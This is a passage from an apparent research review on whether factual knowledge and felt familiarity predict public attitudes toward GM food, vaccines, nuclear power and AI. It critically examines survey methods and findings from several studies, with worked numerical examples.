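The results at the hostile end also come from very few people. Only 47 respondents gave the most negative answer about trust, and only 29 did so about exaggeration. Fonseca and colleagues tried to address this by repeatedly drawing equal numbers from each of the five answer groups. The curve fit better than the line in all 10,000 draws for trust and in 99 percent for exaggeration. This shows that the larger groups did not create the U shape by outweighing the smaller ones. But each draw had to include all 47 or all 29 of the most negative respondents, so this method can't show whether other people with the same view would produce similar results.

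Respondents also took a 12-question true-or-false test. People with more favorable attitudes scored higher, with correlations of .21 for trust and .29 for exaggeration, but only the strongest supporters had knowledge to match their confidence. Scores barely changed between neutral and strongly hostile respondents. The harshest critics therefore seem to have known about as much as neutral respondents while feeling that they knew more, and the UK data do not show that they knew the least.

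The same was true for the question of whether the advantages of GM food outweigh its dangers. The 105 people who disagreed most strongly knew less than those who agreed most strongly, but they were not the least knowledgeable group. Their test scores also probably did not come from a distribution with a single peak. Fonseca and colleagues suspect that the group combined people who distrust genetics in general with older, well-educated people who object to GM food in particular. Of the 105, 92 did not give the most negative answer to either of the other two questions. An average for "extreme opponents" may therefore not describe either kind of person well.

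The UK test had the opposite problem to the one with electrons, because some of its questions were very close to the attitudes it was supposed to explain. Two of the three questions that best predicted attitudes were about whether eating modified fruit could change a person's genes and whether only modified tomatoes contain genes (the earlier example). The correlation between knowledge and approval may therefore come partly from a few mistaken beliefs that make genetic modification seem alarming, rather than from a general lack of scientific knowledge.

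UK adults were fairly good judges of what they knew about science. Their self-ratings correlated with their test scores at .47, compared with about .05 in the pooled German-language studies of AI. This may be partly because the science questions shared some content with the self-ratings, and partly because most adults have had feedback from a biology teacher but few have had similar feedback on AI.

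### Strength and direction

Together, these results suggest that felt familiarity predicts how strongly people hold a view, while factual knowledge predicts which side they take. A simple equation makes the idea easier to test. Let S be a person's felt familiarity and K their factual knowledge. Let m(S) be the typical strength of their attitude, which rises with S, and let p(K) be the probability that they are in favor, which rises with K. If the two work independently, then

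average attitude = m(S) × (2p(K) − 1).

Suppose going from low to high felt familiarity raises the typical strength of people's attitudes from 0.5 to 1.5. The average attitude then rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in a group where 70 percent are in favor, and falls from −0.2 to −0.6 in a group where 30 percent are. The same process links felt familiarity to approval in the first group and to opposition in the second. Where opinion is evenly divided, it doesn't change the average.

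The US results fit this fairly well. About 91 percent of the main sample reported at least some opposition to GM food, so stronger attitudes would mostly mean stronger opposition. The equation also implies that felt familiarity should be associated with opposition mainly among people who know little, since knowledgeable people are more often supporters. Fernbach and colleagues found that this link weakened as test scores rose in their statistical model of the US data, but they found no reliable effect of this kind in France or Germany.

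Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, an early version of the research on "don't know" answers described above, arrived at a similar equation from 84,469 interviews in 34 European countries. They treated negative attitudes to science as the product of two quantities. One is confidence, which rises quickly with the first few right answers and then levels off. The other is the negativity that the deficit model would predict, which falls steadily as knowledge increases. If k is the share of questions a person gets right, the simplest version of their formula is

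negativity = (−k² + 2k + 0.1) × (1 − k).

This gives 0.10 for someone who gets nothing right, 0.44 for someone who gets 40 percent right and 0.11 for someone who gets 90 percent right. People who know almost nothing are not very negative because they lack the confidence to take a firm position. This could explain why the strongest UK critics were not the least knowledgeable people surveyed. But guessing could explain part of this curve, as it could in the later version of the research.

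### Results that differ

Other studies of GM food have found that people who feel knowledgeable are more accepting of it. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* (McFadden, 2016) analyzed a survey of 955 US adults from April 2013. The probability that a respondent agreed that GM crops are safe rose by 7.5 percentage points with each correct answer on a three-question quiz, and by about 13 points with each step on a five-point measure of "perceived knowledge".

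At first glance, the curved model can't explain this. In that survey, 29 percent agreed that GM crops were safe and 35 percent disagreed, so about 45 percent of those who took a side were in favor. Under that model, greater felt familiarity should have made the average attitude slightly more negative or left it unchanged.

Most of the conflict comes from how McFadden measured perceived knowledge, which was by asking whether people agreed that scientific research supported their belief about the safety of GM food. Since most scientists consider GM food safe, supporters have a better reason to agree, whatever they think of their own understanding. A supporter who has merely heard what scientists think would score high, while an opponent who has read widely and knows that most scientists disagree with her would score low. The study therefore provides little evidence about felt familiarity.

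*Objective and Subjective Knowledge* (House et al., 2004) is harder to dismiss. House et al. surveyed people in the United States, England and France and concluded that the relationship between knowledge and acceptance of GM food depends on how researchers measure knowledge. According to Rihn and colleagues' summary, acceptance rose with self-rated knowledge but was not significantly related to tested knowledge. The first result could fit the curved model if most of the people with firm views were in favor. The second fits less easily, because the model requires factual knowledge to predict which side people take. *Distinguishing scientific knowledge* (Rose, Howell and colleagues, 2019) also found that familiarity and factual knowledge had different effects on negative attitudes to GM food, and concluded that researchers should treat them as separate concepts.

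*Examining the relationship between knowledge and attitude extremity on genetic engineering technology* (Min, Shen and Chu, 2021) raises a similar difficulty, using a nationally representative sample of Chinese internet users. Extreme opponents of GM food again combined low factual knowledge with high felt familiarity, but for other uses of genetic engineering, extreme supporters showed this combination. This fits the idea that felt familiarity makes views stronger, but contradicts the idea that knowledge makes people more favorable.

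One possible explanation for the Chinese results is that people who know little but feel well informed adopt whichever view is popular, and hold it strongly. Min and colleagues report that the Chinese public is generally negative about GM food and positive about other applications, so in both cases the overconfident people held the majority view. *Public opinion outweighs knowledge*, which draws on surveys of 5,145 laypeople and 12,268 scientists in mainland China, also treats people's beliefs about what the majority thinks as an important influence on support for genetic modification. Popularity doesn't explain the UK results, where attitudes to genetic science were favorable on average and the overconfident people were its critics.

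Strong attitudes may also produce felt familiarity, rather than the reverse. A person who already detests GM food has a motive to read about it and will probably choose sources that agree with her. Scott et al. (2016) found that disgust predicted support for legal restrictions on GM food even when they controlled for people's judgments of its risks and benefits. If someone's objection is moral or visceral, her sense of being well informed may come from that conviction. Reversing the order of the survey questions does not rule this out, because the conviction may predate the survey by years. Surveys of factual knowledge have the same problem. Experiments that teach people the science, such as those in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019), are better placed to avoid it.

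No direct replication of the US or UK study seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The most useful replication would use a large sample, measure attitudes on a scale from strong support to strong opposition, and measure both what people know about a subject and how much they think they know about it. Researchers would need to interview about 21,000 adults to include 300 people as negative as the 29 in the UK survey, unless they deliberately recruited strong critics.

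## Does the same pattern hold for vaccines and nuclear power?

Experts generally consider vaccines and nuclear power, like GM food, safer than much of the public does. The strongest opponents of GM food know less but feel well informed. If this pattern comes from a general feature of how people form opinions, it should also appear among the strongest opponents of vaccines and nuclear power. Studies so far show fairly clearly that people who distrust vaccines know somewhat less biology, but whether they also feel that they know more depends on how researchers ask. For nuclear power, evidence on felt familiarity is limited.

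### Knowing as much as a doctor

Many American parents delay or refuse vaccination because they fear it could cause autism, although research has found no link. In *Knowing less but presuming more*, Motta, Callaghan and Sylvester (2018) asked whether some people oppose vaccine mandates because they think they understand autism as well as doctors do. In December 2017, they had 1,310 US adults compare their own knowledge of the causes of autism with that of doctors and scientists. Respondents then took a test about autism and said how far they agreed that childhood vaccines cause it.

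In this sample, 36 percent thought they knew at least as much as doctors, and 34 percent at least as much as scientists. Texas A&M University's *Why Vaccine Opponents Think They Know More Than Medical Experts* (2018), the researchers' own summary, reports that 62 percent of the lowest scorers thought they knew at least as much as both groups, compared with 15 percent of the highest scorers. Among the people who believed most strongly that vaccines cause autism, 71 percent thought they knew at least as much as doctors, compared with 28 percent of those who rejected the idea most strongly.

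People who thought they knew more than medical experts were more likely than other respondents to strongly support letting parents send unvaccinated children to public schools (30 percent versus 16 percent). They were also more willing to trust what celebrities and other non-experts say about vaccines.

Asking people to compare themselves with doctors avoids the problem of subtracting a quiz score from a rating, because a layperson who claims to know as much as a doctor about the causes of autism is usually wrong. But her answer also depends on her opinion of doctors, so the measure mixes felt familiarity with distrust of experts. Scientists only partly understand what causes autism, so someone who thinks nobody knows much about it could say she knows as much as her doctor without thinking highly of her own knowledge. Someone who believes that drug companies have corrupted medicine might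 say the same.

McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*. The autism test included a question about the supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Anyone who believes in the link will get that question wrong and will probably oppose the vaccine too. Motta and colleagues thus measured the same belief as both knowledge and an attitude, which guarantees some correlation between the two. McIntosh and colleagues find the same fault in a study that linked anti-vaccine attitudes to overestimating rare dangers, including deaths from smallpox and measles, which are rare because of vaccination.

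The finding about overconfidence is circular in a similar way. If a mother still believes that a vaccine caused her son's autism after several doctors have denied it, she must also think she knows better than they do on this point. Her claim to superior knowledge follows from her disagreement with the doctors, so it can't explain why she disagrees.

The result about policy is less vulnerable to this objection, because a person can oppose vaccine mandates without believing that vaccines cause autism. But it is also weaker evidence about fear of vaccines, because some parents vaccinate their own children and think other parents should be free to choose.

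### Confidence in each answer

McIntosh and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their own study. In January 2022, they surveyed 537 UK adults recruited to match the population in sex, age and ethnicity. Participants judged 23 pairs of opposing statements about the pandemic, on subjects such as whether Covid vaccines are safe and whether lockdowns slow the spread of the virus. Each participant's answers produced a skepticism score from −1 (completely orthodox) to 1 (completely skeptical).

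They then answered 30 true-or-false questions about biology, the history of disease and probability, such as whether antibiotics can kill viruses and whether World War I killed more people than the 1918 flu. The test included no claims about Covid itself, so people couldn't lose points just for being skeptical about it. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident".

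Skeptics tended to know less. A person at the midpoint of the skepticism scale would be expected to score 12.5 percentage points lower than a completely orthodox person, or nearly four questions out of 30. The relationship was modest, since skepticism accounted for 7 percent of the variation in scores. It was stronger for doubts about vaccines and belief in conspiracies (10 percent) and much weaker for doubts about whether the virus was serious enough to justify government restrictions (2 percent).

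When the researchers included all the kinds of skepticism in one model, they found that among people equally skeptical about vaccines and about how the virus spreads, those more skeptical of the restrictions scored slightly higher on knowledge. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that some of these critics had made an informed judgment. A person can understand viruses well and still think that a lockdown does more harm than good.

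The Dunning-Kruger account predicts that skeptics will be confident despite their low scores. To test this, the researchers averaged each person's mean confidence in right answers with their mean confidence in wrong ones, which was meant to separate general confidence from the number of questions a person gets right. Confidence measured this way rose with knowledge (correlation of .26), and skeptics tended to be slightly less confident than other people (correlation of −.12).

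However, the measure still depends partly on knowledge, because people who guess on a true-or-false test are right half the time. Suppose that Ann knows 10 of the 30 answers and Beth knows 24. Both choose "very confident" (4 points) when they know the answer and "not at all confident" (1 point) when they guess, so both judge their own knowledge perfectly. Ann guesses 20 times and gets 20 questions right, half of them by luck. Her confidence averages 2.5 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, and the average of those two numbers, 1.75, is her overall score. Beth gets 27 right, only three of them by luck, and scores 2.33. Beth therefore looks more confident by temperament, even though she and Ann followed the same rule.

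Some of the link between skepticism and low confidence probably arises in this way. Skeptics were probably about as confident as other people with the same test scores. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the correlation between skepticism and confidence shrinks to about −.05 when test scores are held equal, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

This weakens the claim that skeptics are unusually unsure of themselves, but it doesn't support the Dunning-Kruger account. People who don't realize how little they know should be more confident in their wrong answers than other people are in theirs. In this study, participants at every level of knowledge had about the same low confidence in their wrong answers.

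A bigger problem is that the sample contained very few real skeptics. Of the 537 participants, 93 percent had received a Covid vaccine, 24 people said they would refuse one, and 15 were unsure. Only 21 people scored above the midpoint of the skepticism scale, and only two scored above 0.5. The study therefore mostly compares people who accept official advice wholeheartedly with people who accept it with reservations. With GM food, the most striking results came from extreme opponents, so two strong skeptics are far too few to show whether vaccines differ.

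McIntosh and colleagues answer that strong skeptics must be rare in the UK too, since the sample was representative. But matching a sample on sex, age and ethnicity doesn't ensure that it includes the right proportion of people who distrust science, and such people may be less willing to sign up for research. The data were also more than four and a half years old when the study appeared. They come from a time when Covid restrictions were a major political issue, so they may not reflect views of childhood vaccines today.

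The study also didn't measure felt familiarity. Someone may be unsure whether mosquitoes spread Zika and still feel that she understands the Covid vaccine. McIntosh and colleagues describe a 2021 survey by Claessens and colleagues, the source of the Covid quiz mentioned earlier, in which these two kinds of confidence differed. The 2,043 hospital visitors surveyed also said how certain they were of each answer. The lowest scorers were considerably less certain than the highest scorers, even though they gave themselves the same overall rating as everyone else. They seemed to notice their ignorance when they faced specific questions.

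The American and British results may therefore both be right. Opponents of vaccination might claim to know as much as doctors when asked about autism in general, but become unsure when they have to answer questions about biology. Felt familiarity could then still be associated with opposition, but not because ignorant people can't notice their mistakes. A study could test this by asking the same people both kinds of question and including many who refuse vaccines.

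### Distrust of experts

People who are unsure of their own knowledge can still reject expert advice if they don't trust the experts. McIntosh and colleagues favor this explanation of vaccine skepticism, although they did not measure trust.

*I Did My Own Research* (Vranic, Hromatko and Tonković, 2022) reports an online survey of 755 people in June 2020. Participants judged whether 16 arguments were logically valid and guessed how many they had got right. They also rated their trust in science and their belief in Covid conspiracy theories, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. People who overestimated their scores believed slightly more in the conspiracy theories, with a correlation of .12. People who trusted science less also believed more in them, and this correlation was much stronger, at −.66.

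Demographic factors explained 5 percent of the variation in conspiracy belief, and conservatism and overconfidence together explained another 3 percent. Trust explained a further 38 percent, even though the researchers added it to the model last. Adding it reduced the coefficient for overconfidence from .12 to .06.

This comparison exaggerates the importance of trust. The trust questionnaire included statements like "Scientific theories offer weak explanations", and someone who thinks vaccines contain microchips is unlikely to trust the scientists who made them. As with the autism test, the researchers partly measured the same thing twice. The comparison also understates the possible role of overconfidence, because it measured whether people were too sure of their logic rather than their knowledge of vaccines. The overconfidence measure also has the subtraction problem.

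Other research on vaccine refusal supports the view that distrust matters. Ann and Baumann (2023), in *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, reviewed 39 studies and found that people who decline vaccines tend to distrust scientists and drug companies and to place a high moral value on purity and personal liberty. More facts about immunology might do little to change those values.

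Some studies in this review suggest why a person who refuses vaccines might feel well informed. In one, 50 American mothers interviewed about their decisions mentioned reactions that they believed vaccines had caused, health professionals who had advised against vaccination, and experts who seemed to contradict one another. In two large surveys of American parents, those who refused vaccines were more likely to know someone whose child had reacted badly to one. A mother can feel informed because of a story like this, even if the vaccine didn't cause the child's illness, but knowing the story wouldn't raise her score on a biology test.

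Few of the 39 studies used validated questionnaires, and many relied on interviews or on surveys written for a single study. The studies are therefore better evidence of the reasons people give than of how much distrust matters compared with knowledge.

### Eight issues at once

Several of the researchers behind the GM food study later applied the same idea to eight issues on which some of the public rejects a scientific consensus, including climate change, nuclear power and GM food. Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* describes this research, which Light, Fernbach and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2022. Fonseca and colleagues summarize it as finding that, as in the GM food study, opponents of the consensus understood the science less well but said that they understood it.

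McIntosh and colleagues list this study among those that rely on subtracting test scores from self-ratings. The pattern could still hold up despite that objection, as it did in the US survey on GM food.

A pattern found across eight issues may not hold for each one, and climate change was already an exception in the 2017 survey by Fernbach and colleagues. Nuclear power raises a different problem because the decision to build reactors depends partly on cost and on what else could supply the electricity. An engineer might accept every published estimate of reactor safety and still prefer to spend the money on wind farms. Counting her in a survey as an opponent of the scientific consensus would confuse a policy preference with a factual error.

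The two research groups also draw opposite practical lessons. Light suggests that people with extreme views may need to learn how little they know before anyone teaches them the science. McIntosh and colleagues think that skeptics already have some sense of how little they know, and that it would be better to make the information clearer and the people giving it more credible.

### Fear of a nuclear meltdown

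In *The Role of Scientific Knowledge in the Public's Perceptions of Energy Technology*, Stoutenborough and Vedlitz measured factual knowledge and felt familiarity separately, using a survey of 1,525 US adults from May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. The knowledge test had nine true-or-false questions about energy, eight of them based on a government website for children. Respondents also rated from 0 to 10 how well informed they were about six sources of electricity, including nuclear power. The correlation between test scores and average self-ratings was .20, higher than for AI but much lower than for science in the UK.

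Respondents then rated their concern about a nuclear meltdown, pollution from burning coal, and the deaths of birds and bats at wind turbines. Stoutenborough and Vedlitz chose these dangers because, by their account, scientists generally think a meltdown at a well-regulated plant is very unlikely, consider coal pollution a serious problem, and disagree about the harm to birds and bats.

Including coal makes this a better test of the deficit model than the studies of GM food and vaccines. Experts are reassuring about GM food and vaccines, so knowledge should reduce concern whether facts calm people or bring them closer to expert opinion. Because experts are worried about coal, knowledge should reduce concern if facts calm people but increase it if facts bring them closer to expert opinion.

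The researchers controlled for trust, environmental concern, political views and demographics. People with higher test scores were less concerned about a meltdown. Those with nine right answers had roughly half the odds of being in a higher category of concern as those with none. Higher scores went with more concern about coal, although this result was not quite reliable by itself. Test scores made no difference to concern about birds and bats.

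By a rough calculation, the estimates for nuclear power and coal differ by nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain why they have opposite signs. The better informed respondents were closer to the experts' views, whether the experts were reassuring or worried, so knowledge does not seem to make people calmer about every danger.

Stoutenborough and Vedlitz claim more support for this than they have. They analyzed each of three dangers in two ways and report that test scores matched expert opinion in five of the six analyses. Two of those five concern birds and bats. Because experts disagree about that danger, Stoutenborough and Vedlitz counted the absence of any relationship as a match.

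Felt familiarity, by contrast, went with more concern. People who rated themselves as better informed about energy were more concerned about coal pollution and about birds and bats. They were also slightly more concerned about a meltdown, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the average self-rating with people's rating of their knowledge of nuclear power alone, the link with concern about a meltdown disappeared. These results do not support the psychometric prediction that people who feel familiar with a technology fear it less.

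But these results may reflect how people use rating scales. Respondents rated both how well informed they felt and how concerned they were from 0 to 10, and some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This habit alone would make people who feel well informed look more worried about reactors, coal smoke and bats alike. The researchers controlled for other ratings on the same scale, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all of it.

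A similar habit may have affected the test, since some people say "true" when they are unsure. Correct answers were most clearly linked to less concern about a meltdown on three questions, all of which were false statements, such as that wind supplies 10 percent of US electricity. People who tend to agree with statements would get these wrong, and might also be more likely to say that they are concerned. Knowing that a small pellet of uranium yields as much energy as 150 gallons of oil had almost no relation to concern about a meltdown (.02). These results are weak evidence that people feared reactors less because they understood them. Still, a habit of saying "true" can't easily explain why knowledge had opposite relationships with concern about nuclear power and coal, so the test probably measured something relevant.

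Two other American studies also link knowledge to more favorable views of nuclear power. *Preferences, Knowledge, and Citizen Probability Assessments of the Terrorism Risk* (Li, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2012) found that people who knew more about terrorism and nuclear security thought it less likely that nuclear plants increase terrorist attacks. *Knowledge, risk, and policy support* (Stoutenborough, Sturgess and Vedlitz, 2013) found that, after Fukushima, people who knew more about science were more favorable to nuclear energy. But Vedlitz co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

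### Trust in operators and regulators

Ho, Leong and colleagues (2019), in *Science Literacy or Value Predisposition*, pooled 34 studies of nuclear energy, with 32,938 participants in total, to compare how strongly knowledge and trust are related to perceived risk. The average correlation between knowledge and perceived risk was −.04, which is not reliably different from zero. For trust in the government and other responsible authorities, it was −.25. Squaring these correlations shows that trust accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in perceived risk and knowledge for about 0.2 percent.

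The figure for knowledge is hard to interpret because the studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies tested general science knowledge instead of knowledge about nuclear power. But they also included a study by Zhu, Wei and Zhao that, according to its title, was about "perceived knowledge". In that study, unlike some of the others, people with more knowledge saw more risk. If people who score higher on tests are less afraid, and people who rate their own knowledge higher are more afraid, as in the US energy survey, combining the two measures could produce an average close to zero. The pooled result can't show whether the two kinds of knowledge have opposite effects or no effect.

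The result for public acceptance of nuclear energy is more puzzling. The average correlation with knowledge was −.16, so people who knew more tended to be less accepting. Yet Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies as consistently finding the opposite, and Allum and colleagues found a small positive link between quiz scores and favorable attitudes to nuclear power. Ho and colleagues attribute the negative result to differences in how studies measured knowledge.

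Another possibility is that some of the correlations have the wrong sign. The table for perceived risk shows a positive correlation for men (.26), which would mean that men see more danger than women, but according to the text, women see more. Until someone checks the original data, it would be unwise to conclude that knowledge turns people against nuclear power.

Trust doesn't clearly outweigh knowledge in shaping acceptance of nuclear power. The average correlation between trust and acceptance was only .13. It was about twice as high in studies from after the Fukushima accident (.18) as in earlier ones (.09), perhaps because the accident made people think harder about whether the authorities deserved their trust. The correlation between trust and perceived risk was −.47 in Europe but only around −.20 in East Asia and North America, although each figure comes from two or three studies.

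Trust is also partly a judgment about risk. Trusting the company that runs a reactor includes expecting it to prevent accidents, so some correlation between trust and perceived risk is inevitable. That correlation doesn't prove that winning people's trust would reduce their fear.

Whom people trust also matters. In the US energy survey, people who completely trusted the energy industry had about 60 percent lower odds of being more concerned about a meltdown than people who didn't trust it at all. Complete trust in experts, compared with none, raised those odds more than fourfold. The researchers counted environmental groups and the Environmental Protection Agency as experts, along with the Department of Energy, which helps explain this result. Trust in the federal government had no reliable relationship with concern in the main analysis. A general measure of trust could therefore hide large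 effects in opposite directions, much as a general measure of knowledge can.

All of this evidence on nuclear power is at least a decade old. The US survey dates from 2012, and the newest study that Ho and colleagues pooled is from 2016. The role of trust seems to have changed after Fukushima, so the relationships may have changed again since then.

### The three technologies compared

The table sets these results beside those for GM food. "Fairly firm" means that several surveys by different researchers point the same way.

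| Technology | What factual knowledge predicts | What felt familiarity predicts | How firm the results are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | Somewhat less opposition, mainly when the test covers genetics | Stronger views, which in the US mostly means stronger opposition | Knowledge: fairly firm, but the effect is small. Familiarity: fairly firm for the US and Europe, though some studies find more acceptance |
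| Vaccines | Somewhat less skepticism | More opposition when people compare themselves with doctors; skeptics are no surer of their answers to specific questions | Knowledge: fairly firm for Covid, weaker for childhood vaccines because of the circular test. Familiarity: unsettled |
| Nuclear power | Less concern about a meltdown in a US survey, but almost no link with perceived risk in pooled studies | Slightly more concern when people rate their knowledge of energy in general, and no difference when they rate their knowledge of nuclear power | Knowledge: weak, because the pooled studies mix different measures. Familiarity: very weak, with little evidence beyond one survey |

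## Do people who know more facts about AI fear it less or trust it more?

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more enthusiastic about it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 432 people in four groups whether those who know more about AI want to use it more or less. In each group, 64 to 74 percent answered "more". All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at more knowledgeable customers. The deficit model also predicts this, because if knowledge reduces people's fear of a technology, they have one less reason to avoid it.

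Tully and colleagues then ran seven studies that mostly contradicted this forecast. They measured "AI literacy" with a test, so their results concern factual knowledge. People who knew more about AI were usually less receptive to it. In the one study that measured fear, they were also less afraid.

### Less fear without more enthusiasm

In that study, 1,000 members of an online panel answered 17 multiple-choice questions about AI and got 12.5 right on average. They rated four fears from 1 to 7: that AI will turn against humans, make them obsolete, take away their humanity, or leave them unable to connect with one another. They also rated how capable AI is of seven tasks, such as composing a song or piloting a plane. The study measured receptivity as their average agreement with four favorable statements, including that AI products make life easier and have more benefits than drawbacks.

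Each additional correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear, 0.07 points more perceived capability and 0.04 points less receptivity. If Marta gets 15 questions right and Colin gets 10, we would expect Marta to be about half a point less afraid of AI, to rate it about a third of a point more capable, and to be 0.2 points less receptive to it. These differences are small. We calculate from the published statistics that knowledge accounts for a little over 1 percent of the variation in fear and about half a percent of the variation in receptivity.

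Marta fears AI less and thinks it can do more, and both should make her keener to use it. When Tully and colleagues held fear and perceived capability constant, the link between knowledge and lower receptivity became stronger. Something other than fear must therefore make people who know more about AI less receptive to it.

The four fears are also all about what AI will do to humanity as a whole, and none concerns fraud, biased hiring software or bad medical advice. People in the study who knew more about AI worried less about these larger threats, but they may still have seen plenty of danger in particular uses. It is unclear whether they were right to worry less about the larger threats, because experts themselves disagree about them.

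An older survey from Taiwan also links factual knowledge to a more favorable view of AI. *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology* (Wen and Chen) reports on a survey of 502 adults without formal training in AI, conducted in February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Those who scored higher on a 16-point knowledge test saw more benefits in AI, but they were also more supportive of regulating it.

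The Taiwanese test is a poor guide to fear, however. Respondents lost a point each for thinking that AI could already take over the world and that it could already control their minds. They gained a point each for knowing that it could replace human jobs and that it could be used for surveillance. The test therefore favors both people who have no fear of AI and people who have noticed reasons to worry about it.

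Wen and Chen found that people who followed science news saw more benefits in AI too. This pattern doesn't seem to extend to trust everywhere. *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI* (Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure to science-related information had little connection with trust in generative AI in Denmark.

### Seven studies of receptivity

The table shows how Tully and colleagues measured knowledge and receptivity in each study. The correlations are calculated from their test statistics, and those in the last row are rougher than the others.

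| Sample | Measure of knowledge | Measure of receptivity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Index of AI specialists | Agreement with four favorable statements | −.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −.23 |
| 401 online workers | 17 questions | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −.32 |
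| 1,000 online panelists | 17 questions | Agreement with four favorable statements | −.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | −.19 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks | −.24 for tasks needing human qualities, .16 for other tasks |

The findings are impressively consistent given how much the measures differ. Even in the third study, which measured use, frequent users knew less about AI, although working with it ought to have taught them something.

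The two tests mix questions about AI with questions about digital life in general. The researchers wrote 47 questions for the longer test and cut them to 25 after getting criticism from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. The AI questions cover topics such as what training data is for and whether an algorithm can be biased even when its data is correct. The general questions include whether it is wise to keep passwords in a phone's notes and with whom American law forbids sharing medical records.

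For the shorter test, Claude and ChatGPT wrote a question for each of 17 competencies on an established list. Several are very easy. One asks which future application of AI is unlikely, and the answer is time travel. Another asks how people program AI systems, with "by computer code" marked correct and "using data" marked wrong. Marta might lose a point on this one, because she has read that language models learn from examples and could reasonably argue for "using data".

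A test like this partly measures general knowledge. Among the 401 online workers, scores correlated at .51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature, and people with more general knowledge also used AI less. The link between AI knowledge and lower use remained after Tully and colleagues controlled for quiz scores, gender, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology, but a 20-question quiz can't fully control for general knowledge.

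The study of undergraduates has a different problem, which is that a student's refusal to use AI may reflect her views on homework more than her views on AI. The students saw a short essay by ChatGPT and said how they would use such a tool for four assignments, with options ranging from not using it to handing in its work unchanged. Those with lower test scores were willing to use it more. But conscientious students probably know more about most things and also prefer to do their own assignments.

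The comparison of countries has the highest correlation but is the weakest evidence about individuals. Its index measures AI specialists, using job titles, online courses and programming activity, and a country can have thousands of AI engineers while its public knows almost nothing about AI. Doubling a country's score was associated with about 6 percentage points less agreement with the favorable statements, or under 4 points once the researchers controlled for human development. The attitude data also date from late 2021, when few people had used a capable chatbot.

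### Does AI lose its magic?

Tully and colleagues think that AI appeals to people who know little about it because it seems magical to them. For example, Colin may suppose that a program needs a sense of humor to predict how funny a joke is, and marvel that a machine could have one. Marta knows that the program can match patterns in jokes that people have already rated, so she feels less awe and therefore less desire to use it.

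To test this, they asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the sample of 1,006 US adults, those with lower test scores found AI more magical, and those who found it more magical were more willing to hand tasks to it. A mediation analysis estimated that this sense of magic explained 10 to 30 percent of the link between knowledge and receptivity. Among the 1,000 online panelists, seeing AI as magical and then feeling awe could explain the whole link, but the link was much weaker in that sample.

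Mediation analysis can't show what causes what when people answer all the questions in one sitting. Someone already excited about AI may describe it as both magical and useful. The magic scale also partly overlaps with the test. Anyone who knows how AI works has an obvious reason to disagree with the statement that it would look like a magic show "if I could see how artificial intelligence works".

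In one experiment, reported only in the paper's appendix, the researchers did try to manipulate the sense of magic. They had 1,032 US adults read about AI that writes songs. Half read that it was enchanting and awe-inspiring, and the other half read that it was fast and efficient. All then said how likely they would be to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. If magic explains why people who know less about AI are keener to use it, the link between knowing less and being keener should have been stronger in the group that read about enchantment.

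The correlation was slightly stronger (−.12 compared with −.06), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Tully and colleagues call this "directional evidence" for their account, though it would be fairer to say that the experiment did not support it.

In the study of fear, people with lower scores thought AI less capable of things that seem to require a human mind, and a follow-up with 203 people found no relationship between knowledge and perceived capability. These results are odd if, as the theory holds, people like Colin are in awe of AI because it does such things. Someone can be amazed by a feat and still doubt that it happens reliably, but we might expect the people who are most impressed by AI to think it can do more.

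### Which tasks people want to hand over

The best evidence for the theory comes from comparing tasks. In the study with 26 tasks, people who knew less about AI were keener on it overall, but the gap was smaller for tasks that seem to need fewer distinctively human qualities. The final study tested this directly with ten pairs of tasks, each pair from a single field. In journalism, one group considered AI that writes an opinionated editorial, and the other considered AI that checks facts and sources. In medicine, the pair was end-of-life counseling and analyzing test results.

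For tasks that call for human qualities, each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.12-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale. For other tasks, it was associated with a 0.08-point higher preference, as the theory predicts. People don't find it magical that a computer can calculate how much fabric a clothing factory needs, so nothing offsets Marta's greater confidence in AI.

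But the study did not measure magic or awe. A simpler description of the reversal is that people who knew more distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of task. Participants one standard deviation below the average test score preferred AI about 0.6 points more for tasks that need no human qualities than for tasks that do. For those one standard deviation above the average, the difference was about 1.7 points. People may get better at judging which tasks suit AI as they learn about it.

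The reversal may also arise because people without firm views choose the middle of the scale. Suppose most people want a human to comfort the dying but are happy for a computer to manage hotel bookings. Someone who answers "indifferent" to both will look unusually keen on AI in the first case and unusually reluctant in the second. If such people also score low on the test, the reversal will appear whether or not they see AI as magical.

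Careless answers would have a similar effect. A person who clicks at random gets about 4 of the 17 questions right. On the five-point scale for how often people use AI tools, random clicking gives an average of 3, while the average among the 401 online workers was about 1.8. Careless respondents therefore look like people who know little about AI but use it heavily. By a rough calculation, a dozen of them would produce a correlation of −.18, even if knowledge and use were unrelated among everyone else.

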